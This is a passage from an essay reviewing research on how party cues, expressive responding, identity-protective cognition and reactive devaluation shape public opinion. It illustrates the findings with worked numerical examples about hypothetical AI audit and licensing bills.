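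In their editorials, 54 per cent of the students who knew that Democrats opposed the programme portrayed it as harsh on balance, for example by expecting it to push people into menial work, compared with 16 per cent of the other students. Students who knew of the opposition also rated the programme as more conservative and put less weight on personal responsibility. When Cohen adjusted statistically for these differences, the effect of the party's position disappeared.

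This pattern suggests inference, but loyalty could also produce it. A student who turned against the programme because her party had done so might then picture it as harsh to justify herself. Cohen randomly assigned the party's position but not the students' picture of the programme, so he could not tell whether the picture or the opposition came first.

One result points towards loyalty. Students who read a version of the report with scientific evidence that the programme worked rated its arguments as equally strong whether or not they knew that Democrats opposed the programme. Yet the party's position affected their support as much as other students'. With 49 students divided into four groups, though, Cohen could easily have missed a difference.

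Researchers can also describe a policy in more detail, so that people have less to guess. In the example, a full description of the audit bill would remove any effect of the endorsement that came from people guessing what the bill contained. The endorsement would then shift support by 20 points if people had responded only out of loyalty, by 8 in the mixed case, and by zero if they had only used it to infer the bill's contents.

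NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes research by Tappin and McKay in which people who received clear information about a policy were less likely to base their opinions on party cues. Encouraging people to think harder about politics did not measurably reduce the parties' influence.

The effect of information is what one would expect if people use cues to fill gaps in their knowledge, but it doesn't prove that they do. Learning what a bill contains may also make people sure enough of their own views to resist party loyalty. Encouraging people to think harder may have failed because they lacked facts rather than effort, which would fit with Cohen's students, who read carefully and followed their party anyway. It may also have failed because few people thought harder when asked.

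Even a complete description of a policy leaves readers to infer some of its effects. Cohen's reports listed monthly payments and time limits, but students still had to guess whether generous benefits would discourage people from working. A voter could know every clause of an audit bill and still have no idea whether auditors would find a dangerous fault. She might reasonably look to her party for an answer. An experimenter who assumed that the text left nothing to infer would then mistake her trust in the party's judgment for loyalty to the party.

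### Whether arguments still count

People can follow their party and still consider a policy's content. John Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) reported two experiments that varied both the parties' positions and the policy itself. When people read even a modest description of a policy, its content affected their attitudes at least as much as the party cues did. The cues also did not stop them from thinking about the policy.

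Bullock's results differ sharply from Cohen's, although both gave people details of the policy. Cohen deliberately chose students with strong political commitments and described the parties as almost unanimous, both of which would tend to increase the party's influence. Bullock points out that in ordinary life people rarely come across even modest descriptions of policies. Voters might therefore follow their party on an AI audit bill even if they could judge it on its content, because nobody has told them what it would do.

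Polarisation between the parties may also change how people respond to arguments. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, gave Americans stronger and weaker arguments about oil drilling and a path to legal status for some young immigrants. The stronger argument tended to persuade people who were not told that the parties were polarised. But people who read that the parties were far apart and internally united tended to follow their own party even when it had the weaker argument, and they were more confident in the opinions they formed this way.

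A much broader experiment gives more reason for hope. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. They examined whether the messages still persuaded American partisans who had learned that their own leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leaders' positions influenced people's attitudes, often more strongly than the messages did, but the researchers found no evidence that those positions made people less receptive to the messages.

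Invented numbers make the result clearer. Suppose a message about audits raises support by 5 points when people read it alone, and a leader's opposition lowers support by 8 points when people hear of it alone. If people treat the two as separate pieces of information, those who receive both should change by

5 − 8 = −3 points.

If the leader's opposition made people dismiss the message, the change would instead be −8 points. Tappin and colleagues found the additive pattern.

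A message can have as much effect as it would have had without the leader's opposition and still leave most of a party's supporters on their leader's side. A campaigner who saw support fall by 3 points could easily miss this effect and conclude that partisans had refused to listen.

The additive pattern does not settle whether loyalty or inference leads people to follow leaders. A Republican could be moved a little by an argument and more by Trump either out of loyalty or because they regard him as a well-informed adviser. The pattern does count against a strong version of the loyalty account, in which people stop considering evidence as soon as they know their side's position.

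Druckman and his co-authors did find that arguments lost some of their force. Their participants, unlike those in the later study, were told about a general division between the parties and not only about one leader's view, so both findings could be correct. But their finding came from two issues, while the later one held across 24 issues, across demographic groups and in settings with different cues, so it is a safer basis for a general claim about whether partisans listen to arguments.

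### From the laboratory to the news

Experimenters usually write their own news reports and make the party cues easy to notice. Skytte (2025) instead used real news reports and found that their party cues had only weak effects.

One likely reason is that a real news report contains much besides the parties' positions. A story about an AI bill might mention its Republican sponsor once, then describe the cost to developers, a recent accident, a company's objections and a disagreement within the party. Readers may miss the sponsor's party or form a view from the other material. In Cohen's reports, by contrast, 95 per cent of one party took one side and 90 per cent of the other party took the opposite side, so the division was hard to miss.

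The policies differ too. Cohen's students could not have had an opinion about a proposal he had just invented. People who read a real report may have known for months where their party stands, in which case the report gives them no new cue. Suppose a party's endorsement of a bill raised approval among the party's supporters from 40 to 60 per cent in the spring. An experimenter who showed them a story about the endorsement in the autumn might find no further change, but would be wrong to conclude that the party had never influenced them. Researchers call this problem pretreatment, because people have received the treatment before the experiment begins.

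A party's decision could therefore have a strong effect even if a single report has a weak one. To measure the effect of a decision, researchers need a party that publicly changes its position and a survey of the same people before and after the change.

For *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard surveyed the same citizens in five rounds around the time that Danish parties suddenly reversed their positions on two major welfare issues. The parties' supporters changed their opinions quickly and substantially, even when the new position contradicted the view they had held before.

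*Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, by Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, found a similar pattern in Finland. It examined two structural reforms that cut back welfare, and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to measures their preferred parties had initiated. Citizens generally like welfare programmes, yet the parties that cut them often lose few votes. This may be partly because those parties' supporters come to accept the cuts.

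These are quasi-experiments, in which researchers use a real event in place of random assignment. Because the same Danes answered before and after, Slothuus and Bisgaard could rule out that people had merely switched to a party whose new position suited them. But when a party reverses its position, its leaders give interviews, publish figures and argue that circumstances have changed, and newspapers report this for weeks. Some supporters may have been persuaded by these arguments, and might have been persuaded whoever made them. The Danish evidence is a good measure of how far supporters move with their party, but it cannot separate the effect of the party's name from the effect of its arguments.

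A party's real reversal can therefore change its supporters' views more than a real news report does. Supporters hear about the reversal repeatedly, from people they trust, and with reasons attached. A survey experiment can separate the effect of the party's name from the effect of those reasons, but only by putting people in a situation they seldom meet.

The two Nordic studies also suggest that people follow their party even on questions that matter to them. Welfare reforms affect people's incomes, so a supporter who accepts a cut may lose money. Few voters have such a direct stake in whether an AI developer must report incidents, so self-interest is less likely to stop them from following their party on that question.

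### The objection that partisans simply agree

The political scientist Anthony Fowler and his colleagues object that much apparent party loyalty may be agreement about policy. For example, a woman who became a Republican because she opposes regulation may look like a loyalist when she opposes AI licensing along with her party. Even if she dislikes the party's candidate, voting for him may be the best way to get the policies she wants.

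The objection applies most strongly to polls and voting records, and random assignment answers part of it. In the invented example, existing agreement can explain why 40 per cent of people support the audit bill without hearing of an endorsement, but not why support is 20 points higher among those who hear of one.

Agreement with the party's policies could still explain the shift indirectly. Suppose a man has found over the years that he agrees with his party on nine out of ten bills once he has studied them. When it endorses a bill he hasn't studied, he can reasonably expect to agree again. He would be following his party because of its policies, as Fowler would predict. Simple cue experiments cannot distinguish this kind of inference from loyalty.

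Many experiments also use obscure or invented policies, on which few people have a settled view. Someone with no opinion about a tax proposal gives up nothing by adopting her party's position. The finding that Republicans resist Trump's liberal cues on issues they care about suggests that they would be slower to abandon a conviction than to adopt a position on an issue they had no view about.

Some of the evidence is harder to explain as agreement. Cohen's liberal students knew the Democrats' policy paid only $250 a month, and students like them rejected that policy when it had no party label. Supporters of the Danish parties adopted positions that contradicted opinions they had already given an interviewer. Fowler could reply that the students had learned there was a good case for stringent benefits, and that the Danes had learned their country could no longer afford its old arrangements.

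To rule this reply out, a researcher would need to record people's views on a policy after they had studied it, then reverse their party's position without giving them any new reason to change their minds. Real parties almost never change position without offering reasons, and a researcher who invented an unexplained reversal would have to persuade people that it had happened.

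## Stances as signs of membership

A voter who follows his party out of loyalty, without asking whether a policy would work, seems to neglect his own interests. But this neglect costs him very little, because his opinion almost never decides what happens. Suppose a law requiring AI audits would be worth $100,000 to him, perhaps because it would prevent a failure that would wipe out his savings. If his vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding whether the law passes, then voting for it is worth, on average,

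$100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $0.01.

A person whose friends despise a safety law may be better off opposing it, even though he would lose $100,000 if enough other people did the same. One person's opposition is so unlikely to change the outcome that his expected loss from it is only about a cent, and most people value an evening without an argument more than that.

*Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014) points out that self-interest should weigh more in shopping than in voting, because a shopper's choice usually determines what she gets. If the man could buy the same protection for himself, turning it down to please his friends would cost him the full $100,000.

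### Expressive benefit

Brennan and Lomasky (1993), in *Democracy and Decision*, built a theory of voting on this difference. They argue that even fully rational voters will not consistently vote for the outcomes they prefer, because a vote also expresses something. Hamlin and Jennings (2011), in *Expressive Political Behaviour*, define an expressive benefit more exactly as one that comes from what an act means, rather than from what it brings about or how pleasant it is to do. A woman who puts up a sign against AI licensing gains an expressive benefit if the sign matters to her as a statement of who she is. If she only hopes to change her neighbours' minds, her motive is instrumental.

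Most acts involve both motives, and Hamlin and Jennings expect the expressive one to win more often when acting on it sacrifices little. They imagine a committee member who would choose one option for its consequences and another for what it expresses. Suppose, using invented figures, that the expressive option would cost her $500 if the committee adopted it, and that voting for it is worth $5 to her. With the same values, she should reject it if she is the only member, but vote for it if the committee is so large that her vote has less than a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the matter.

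Brennan and Lomasky compare voting to cheering at a match. Hamlin and Jennings find the comparison weak, because a Manchester United fan doesn't cheer against his own team just because his cheering won't affect the result. The comparison shows why people might bother to express themselves, but not why they would express support for something they don't want. Dinner party conversation is a closer parallel to stating a political opinion, since guests may praise ideas they would never choose if the decision were theirs.

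It is not obvious how friends' approval could influence a secret ballot or an answer to an anonymous poll, since nobody sees either. Hamlin and Jennings suggest that people can be their own audience, much as donors to charity privately feel good about giving. They also suggest that someone who wants to support a cause publicly may need to vote for it in private to keep her integrity. Similarly, a man who mocks AI audits in front of his friends might feel like a hypocrite if he told a pollster that he favoured audits.

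The philosopher Barnett rejects the view that voting to change an outcome is irrational. He argues that it can be rational if the stakes and the chance of being decisive are both high enough, and that ordinary elections often meet both conditions. The one-cent figure counts only what the voter himself would gain. If the audit law were worth an average of $100 to each of 300 million people, a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding its fate would be worth

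$100 × 300,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $3,000

to the country. Someone who cares even slightly about strangers therefore has a reason to find out whether audits work. The calculation still leaves self-interested voters with little reason to do so, and it gives the others a reason only if they think about the policy's effects on everyone.

### The commons problem

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, applied similar reasoning to beliefs about danger. His research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, uses climate change as an example. An ordinary person's mistake about the climate has no effect on the risks she faces, because nothing she does as a voter or consumer matters enough to change them. But if she disagrees with her peers about it, people whose emotional and material support she wants may shun her. So it makes sense for her to interpret the evidence to fit her group's view.

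Kahan calls the result a tragedy of the risk-perceptions commons. In the classic version, each herder gains by putting one more cow on a shared pasture, and together they ruin it. Here the shared resource is a public that can recognise dangers and respond to them. Each person protects her friendships and loses almost nothing herself, but if everyone does this, the country may choose bad policies.

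The argument is weaker when a person's own mistake would harm her. Someone who wrongly trusts a chatbot's medical advice may become ill, whatever her friends think of chatbots. A mistaken opinion on licensing AI developers wouldn't harm her in that way. The argument also depends on her friends caring about the subject. If nobody in her circle mentions licensing, she gains nothing socially by holding a particular view, and she might as well go by what she has read.

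### When a stance is informative

Friends can reward a stance as a sign of membership only if it helps them tell members from outsiders. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much it helps. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a stranger belongs to his party, and then learns that she opposes AI licensing. If 90 per cent of members and 60 per cent of outsiders oppose it, the chance that she is a member becomes

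(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60 per cent.

If 90 per cent of members but only 10 per cent of outsiders oppose licensing, it becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90 per cent.

The stance is equally common among members in both cases. It is a better signal in the second case because few outsiders share it. The same arithmetic applies to a stranger who rejects the stance:

| Members who hold the stance | Outsiders who hold it | Chance of membership if she holds it | Chance of membership if she rejects it |
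|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

Even where the parties mostly agree, rejecting the shared stance lowers the observer's estimate that someone belongs to the party by 30 points, while holding it raises the estimate by only 10. A member may therefore avoid criticising a position even though holding it does little to show that she belongs. The same calculation applies to supporters and opponents of licensing, and to any group that people want to be seen as part of, including a generation. It also works with actual poll figures on AI measures.

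Polarisation can reinforce itself because a more polarised stance is a better signal of membership. Suppose 60 per cent of members and 40 per cent of outsiders oppose licensing, so that a person's opposition raises an observer's estimate of the chance that they are a member from 50 to 60 per cent. Some members who had no strong view now oppose licensing to fit in, and some outsiders drop their opposition to avoid being taken for members. When the figures reach 70 and 30 per cent, opposition raises the estimate to 70 per cent, which gives still more people a reason to switch, even though licensing itself has not changed.

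This process affects only people who notice what the two groups think and care how others see them. An engineer who has worked with licensed technologies may keep her opinion however much others disapprove. The arithmetic shows only that such a spiral is possible. To show that one had occurred, a researcher would need evidence that people changed their minds because the gap had widened, rather than because, say, a party leader gave a speech.

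### Extreme and implausible positions

A person's friends usually know which party she supports, so they learn nothing new from an ordinary party stance, but they may be less sure how committed she is. In *A Tribal Mind* (2022), the philosopher Eric Funkhouser argues that some beliefs signal group identity or commitment to the group, and that people benefit from the impression these beliefs make on others. A belief's value as a signal depends little on whether it is true.

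Daniel Williams, another philosopher, goes further in *Signalling, Commitment, and Strategic Absurdities* (2022), which explores the hypothesis that groups embrace some beliefs because outsiders find them absurd. A person could reach a sensible belief by looking at the evidence, so holding it shows little about their loyalty. An absurd belief damages their standing with everyone outside the group, and few people would accept that unless they intended to stay in the group.

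Suppose half the members of a party are devoted and half are casual. Opposition to AI licensing is almost universal in the party, at 95 per cent of devoted members and 90 per cent of casual ones, so it raises the estimate that a particular member is devoted from 50 to only about 51 per cent. Now suppose that 30 per cent of devoted members and 3 per cent of casual ones also say that no AI system has ever harmed anyone. The estimate for a member who says this becomes

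30 ÷ (30 + 3) ≈ 91 per cent.

A supporter of a pause could signal devotion to her own side just as well by saying that the next model is certain to kill everyone. But staying silent about such claims does little harm to a member's standing, because most devoted members don't make them either. In this example, the estimated chance that a silent member is devoted falls only to about 42 per cent. An extreme claim can therefore be a very strong signal of devotion without becoming a condition of membership.

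Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, applied a related idea to public controversies in *The Toxoplasma of Rage* (2014). He asked why activists often become known for their most doubtful cases. His examples include the animal-rights group PETA, whose provocative campaigns get far more attention than the work of quieter organisations with similar aims. He argued that defending a dubious case shows more commitment than taking the right side in a clear-cut one, which nearly everyone does. It also provokes opponents into replying, which spreads the argument.

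Alexander's account is partly about which cases become famous, which suggests another explanation for the extreme positions people see. If outrageous claims spread most widely, a party can look full of extremists even though few of its members have made such claims. Those who did may have been sincere or trusted a bad source, so an outsider cannot tell that a belief signals loyalty just because it is absurd.

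Another difficulty is that making an absurd claim is not always risky. Someone posting anonymously can make one without losing a friend or a job, and a signal that anyone can send at little risk is a poor guide to commitment. When such a claim does cause damage, some of it may fall on the group. A party that wants to win over undecided voters has reason to discourage members who make it look ridiculous, and those members could lose standing for the claims that were supposed to earn it. Williams presents his proposal as a hypothesis and sets out predictions that could distinguish it from other explanations, so it would be premature to treat it as an established account of why people oppose or support AI rules.

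Expressive voting has no simple connection with extremism either. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2019) reproduces Brennan and Lomasky's suggestion that because voters give up almost nothing by voting, they tend to express extremes of both altruism and malice. But a later model by Brennan and Alan Hamlin, which Hamlin and Jennings discuss, predicts that moderates will vote while extremists stay at home, because no major party is close enough to the extremists' views for them to identify with it. Tests of that prediction have had mixed results.

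### Insincere answers and the photograph test

A person who takes up a stance for social reasons may not believe it. A Republican could tell his friends, or a pollster, that the economy is thriving under a Republican president while privately thinking that it isn't. Or he could sincerely believe that it is thriving, because he trusts people who say so or focuses on the figures he likes. His answer would be a sign of membership in both cases, but he would probably rely on it when deciding whether to buy a house only if he believed it.

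In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan argues that people hold different kinds of beliefs about a danger such as climate change because they draw inferences for different purposes. Sometimes they want to use scientific knowledge, and at other times they want to enjoy belonging to a group. A farmer might plan his crops around a warmer climate and deny at church that the climate is changing, without feeling that he has lied in either place. A survey question could prompt him to answer in either frame of mind.

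To detect insincere answers, researchers need a question that no honest person would get wrong. The political scientist Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks of YouGov found one in January 2017, after President Trump's press secretary claimed that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. They began surveying 1,388 American adults the day after the claim (Schaffner and Luks, 2017, *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*). Everyone saw photographs of the crowds at Trump's inauguration and at Barack Obama's. Half were asked which photograph came from which event, and the other half were asked only which photograph showed more people.

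| Wrong answers | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Nonvoters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inauguration is which? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photograph has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

Someone who had never seen the photographs could honestly mislabel them, so the 41 per cent figure reflects both ignorance and loyalty. People could answer the other question just by looking at the photographs, in which Obama's crowd was plainly larger. The 2 or 3 per cent of other respondents who got it wrong give a rough idea of how many people click carelessly. If Trump voters were no more careless, about 12 or 13 per cent of them gave an answer they could see was false.

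The study, published in full in 2018, is strong evidence that expressive responding exists. But 85 per cent of Trump voters did not give the wrong answer. Some of them may not have recognised the photographs, and so not known that the question was political. Others may have recognised them and answered honestly anyway. A few of those who answered wrongly may have wanted to annoy the pollster, which is expressive but not quite a display of loyalty.

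The original study was not preregistered, meaning that the researchers had not publicly committed to an analysis plan in advance. Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated it more than two years after the inauguration and found the same pattern but a smaller effect. According to PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024), more Republicans than Democrats again picked the wrong photograph. The controversy had faded by then, so fewer people may have recognised the pictures or cared about them. The question gave Democrats no reason to lie, so neither study shows how often they would lie when the facts embarrassed their side.

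### Paying for accurate answers

People in both parties get many factual questions wrong in a direction that suits their side. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, cite a 1988 survey that asked whether unemployment had improved since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 per cent under a Republican president. More than 80 per cent of strong Republicans said it had improved, compared with about 30 per cent of strong Democrats. In 1996, after the federal deficit had shrunk sharply under a Democratic president, 39 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans said it had shrunk.

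To find out how many of these answers were expressive, Prior and colleagues ran two national surveys, in 2004 and 2008, that asked about subjects such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of petrol. They paid some respondents $1 or $2 for each correct answer and the others nothing. Because George W. Bush was president, they counted an error as congenial if a Republican's answer made the economy look better than it was, or a Democrat's made it look worse. They measured partisan bias as the share of congenial errors minus the share of uncongenial ones.

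Bias was 11.5 percentage points without payment (39.6 − 28.1) and 6.1 points with payment (34.8 − 28.7), so payment removed almost half of the bias. Given the sample sizes, the true reduction could be anywhere from nearly nothing to about 10 points.

In the 2008 survey, a third group received no money but read a message saying that accurate answers were really important to the research. This worked about as well as payment:

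| 2008 survey | Congenial errors | Correct answers | Uncongenial errors | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |

The appeal reduced bias but hardly changed the share of correct answers, which should have risen if people had known the truth and hidden it. Instead, the share of wrong answers that reflected badly on the person's own party rose. Many people apparently had no idea of the right figure, so they guessed in their party's favour when little depended on it and guessed the other way when they tried to be fair. Payment did raise the share of correct answers, from 32.3 to 36.5 per cent when Prior and colleagues combined the two surveys, so some people may have known more than they first revealed.

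Two other results are relevant to political polls. In the 2008 survey, the people who knew most about politics showed the largest bias without an incentive, but not with one. Incentives also appeared to have only about half as much effect when the questions named President Bush, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also paid people who admitted that they did not know. Suppose a question has four possible answers and pays $1 for the right one and 30 cents for "don't know". Someone with no idea would earn an average of 25 cents by guessing, so she does better to say she doesn't know. Without the payment, she might have picked the answer that flattered her party. Small payments for correct and "don't know" answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers.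 Bullock and colleagues conclude that the gap in factual beliefs may be largely illusory, and that Americans know little about politics but often recognise this.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret these results. If payment narrows the gap, people may have stopped lying, thought harder, or worked out which answer the researchers would count as correct. A Republican who distrusts official statistics might give the official unemployment rate for $2 without believing it. An unchanged gap is also ambiguous, because $2 may be too little to outweigh the pleasure of praising one's own side.

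Matthew Graham of Temple University tried to avoid part of this problem by paying for correct predictions. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes Graham's experiment with more than 2,800 Americans in April and May 2025, when Republicans had suddenly become more optimistic about the economy than Democrats. Participants predicted growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released, so nobody could look up the answers. Some were offered $2 for a correct prediction.

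Without the incentive, Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations, a measure of distance relative to how widely answers vary. With the incentive, the gap was 0.38, which was not a statistically significant change. People who could earn money spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, so the incentive made them try harder. Graham concludes that the partisan gap was mostly genuine, though he does not rule out a small expressive effect.

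He also told Dolan that about 40 per cent of earlier published estimates had found no effect of this kind. Expressive responding evidently depends on the question. It may be common when people are asked for an obscure figure they have never thought about, and rarer when they already have a general impression, such as that the economy is in trouble. A poll gap on whether AI firms already test their models could therefore shrink if respondents were paid, while a gap on whether AI will do more harm than good might not.

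### Identity-protective cognition

A sincere belief can still be based more on group membership than on evidence. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. People weigh evidence in ways that protect the beliefs their group expects of them. Someone might glance at a report that audits failed and accept it because it suits her side, but search a report that audits worked until she finds a mistake. She may not notice that she treats the two reports differently.

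If this account is right, education may not bring people's views closer together, because people who reason well can also be good at finding faults in unwelcome evidence. The Cultural Cognition Project reports a study in *Nature Climate Change* in which the members of the public with the most scientific knowledge and the strongest technical reasoning skills were not the most concerned about climate change. Cultural groups disagreed most among these people.

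That study compared people who already differed in many ways. Kahan and colleagues followed it with an experiment, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), which showed about 1,100 Americans a small table of results. In one version, the table described patients with a rash, some of whom had used a new skin cream:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
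| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Patients did better without the cream, since 107 of the 128 who did not use it improved (84 per cent), compared with 223 of the 298 who did (75 per cent). The cream can look effective because 223 is much larger than 107. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of banning concealed handguns in some cities, with crime falling or rising in place of the rash getting better or worse. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct conclusion was reversed.

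People who were good with numbers read the skin-cream table correctly more often than others did. On the handgun table, their skill helped mainly when the correct reading suited their politics, so the gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among people who were good with numbers. Kahan and colleagues suggest that these people accepted a first impression they liked and did the arithmetic when they disliked it.

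Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand challenged this interpretation in *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). People with different politics usually have different prior beliefs about guns, and even someone trying only to be accurate will judge surprising evidence more harshly. An experiment that randomly assigns a study's conclusion does not randomly assign participants' politics or prior beliefs, so it cannot show which of the two caused the difference in how they judged the evidence.

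An invented study of AI audits shows how large this effect can be. It reports that audits don't work, and two readers each think there is an even chance that it is a good study. They agree that a good study reaches the right conclusion 90 per cent of the time, while a bad one is no better than a coin toss. One reader is 90 per cent sure that audits work. In her view, a good study would report failure with a probability of

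0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18,

compared with 0.5 for a bad study. Having seen the result, she should think the chance that the study is good is

0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.5) ≈ 26 per cent.

The other reader is 90 per cent sure that audits don't work. For him, a good study would report failure with a probability of 0.82, so he should put the chance at

0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.5) ≈ 62 per cent.

The readers disagree sharply about the study's quality, although neither is judging it out of loyalty to a group. Their prior beliefs may have come from their parties. If so, group membership still matters, but it acted earlier, by influencing whom they trusted or what they read, and did not distort how they judged this study.

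Researchers cannot assign numeracy at random either. Numerate Americans may, for example, read more about politics and hold firmer prior beliefs as a result. If so, a wider partisan gap among them would not show that they had used their numeracy to protect an identity.

A later test casts doubt on the wider gap itself. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) studied a sample designed to represent the US population and found no sign that numerate people are especially prone to bend evidence towards their politics. The bias could still affect people of all abilities equally, so the result counts against Kahan's claim about numeracy more than against identity-protective cognition as a whole.

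If skill does not make the bias worse, the climate survey's result also needs a different explanation. People who know a lot about science may also follow politics closely and so know better what their own side thinks. Those on opposite sides could be further apart because they have heard more from the people they trust, without being any better at explaining evidence away.

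## Opposing a measure because of who supports it

Opposition by association means opposing a measure because a group one dislikes supports it. A Republican who doesn't know what his own leaders think of AI audits might still turn against the audits on hearing that a Democratic senator he can't stand has proposed them. He would be reacting against the senator's position rather than following his own party's.

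An experiment that only compares one party's backing with the other's cannot show whether people are following their own party or reacting against the other. Suppose 58 per cent of Republicans favour an audit bill when they hear that Republican leaders back it, and 42 per cent when they hear that Democratic leaders do. If 42 per cent also favour it when they hear nothing about its backers, the whole 16-point difference comes from Republicans following their own party. If 58 per cent do, the whole difference comes from Republicans reacting against Democrats. Researchers therefore need a control group that hears nothing about who backs the bill.

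In a country with two main parties, even a control group does not show whether people oppose a bill because they dislike its supporters. Republicans who hear that Democrats support a bill may assume that their own party opposes it, and follow that assumed position. A better test compares how much Republicans like a bill when only their own party backs it and when both parties do. If they like it less when Democrats also back it, that suggests they are reacting against Democrats and not just following their own party.

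It can also be reasonable to doubt a measure because a rival supports it, or to favor one because a trusted ally does. A voter who has read ten technology bills by the same senator and disliked all of them has good reason to be wary of the eleventh.

### Reactive devaluation

The best-known research on the subject, which began with negotiations between enemies, is on reactive devaluation, or thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described it in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991). In a Cold War experiment, they and their colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When they attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 per cent thought it would favour the United States or treat both sides evenly. The figure was 80 per cent when they attributed it to unnamed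 policy analysts, and 44 per cent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

If the analysts serve as a rough control, Gorbachev's name lowered the figure by 36 percentage points, while Reagan's raised it by only 10. But the pedestrians had a sensible reason to be suspicious, because Gorbachev was bargaining for the other side and was unlikely to propose cuts that would leave his own country weaker. Democrats and Republicans are not bargaining against each other in that way over a law on AI testing, so one party's support for it should be weaker evidence that it would harm the other.

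Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) ran a similar test in Israel, using a real peace plan that Israeli negotiators had written. Israeli Jews rated it less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to the Israeli government. The lower ratings were a mistake about this plan, since the participants' own side had written it, but they were not necessarily unreasonable, because the participants didn't know this.

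In another study, Ross and Stillinger found that people can value a proposal less simply because it has been offered. Students at Stanford University were campaigning for the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. The researchers described two compromise plans, then told some students that the university was about to adopt the first and others that it was about to adopt the second. Students tended to see whichever plan they were told would be adopted as the smaller concession. Both plans came from the university, so distrust of it cannot easily explain why the two groups ranked them differently.

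Supporters of strict AI rules could fall into the same habit. An advocate who has demanded mandatory testing for years might call it a token gesture once OpenAI asks Congress for it. He would have a good reason if he had found a loophole in the company's version, but if he has not read it, he is probably reacting to the company.

### Rival leaders

In *Polarizing Cues*, Nicholson (2012) tested whether American party leaders' endorsements turn the other party's voters against a policy. In survey experiments during the 2008 presidential campaign, he told some people that Barack Obama or John McCain supported a policy on immigration or housing. The candidates' endorsements turned the other party's supporters against the policy but did not win over their own. An endorsement by President George W. Bush had the same effect on Democrats and Republicans. Naming only the party did not have this polarising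 effect.

These results are the opposite of what one would expect from the experiments in which people followed their own side. Pretreatment may explain this, since many of Nicholson's participants may already have known where their own candidate stood. Bush was also very unpopular by 2008. The difference between leaders and party names still matters for AI policy, because it suggests that a bill's fate could depend on which politician becomes its public face.

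Phillip Ehret, Leaf Van Boven and David Sherman found that both Democrats and Republicans favored a climate policy more when their own party had proposed it than when the other party had. This is good evidence that the tendency is not confined to one party, but the comparison does not show how much of the preference came from dislike of the other party.

*The Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences*, by Blatte, Piccoli and Zachem, reports suggestive evidence that Donald Trump's endorsement makes people less likely to vote for a hypothetical Republican in a general election. Republicans gave more weight to the candidate's policies than to the endorsement, while Democrats showed no sign of doing so. A Democrat could defend giving weight to the endorsement because a candidate whom Trump endorses will probably side with him in Congress on many other issues. That defense would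 not apply to an audit law Trump endorsed, because passing the law would not give him support on other issues in Congress.

### Putting a price on the push

In October 2025, the polling firm Public First tried to measure partisanship in dollars for the news outlet POLITICO. It showed 2,051 American adults pairs of hypothetical bills. Each bill came with its measurable effects, such as a change in taxes, jobs or grocery prices, and a note of whether Trump, Republican lawmakers or Democrats supported or opposed it. From people's choices, the pollsters worked out how large a tax change would cancel out an endorsement. Newsmax (2025) reports these figures for the typical voter:

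| Voters in 2024 | Who backs the bill | Monthly tax change at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | Trump | $65 increase |
| Trump voters | Republicans, without Trump | $27 increase |
| Harris voters | Democrats | $61 increase |
| Harris voters | Trump | $33 cut |

Only the $33 figure measures opposition by association. It means the typical Harris voter would turn down a tax cut of up to about $400 a year if it came in a bill Trump supported. Harris voters would also give up more than 1,000 new jobs in their state, or 40 cents off the price of eggs, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025).

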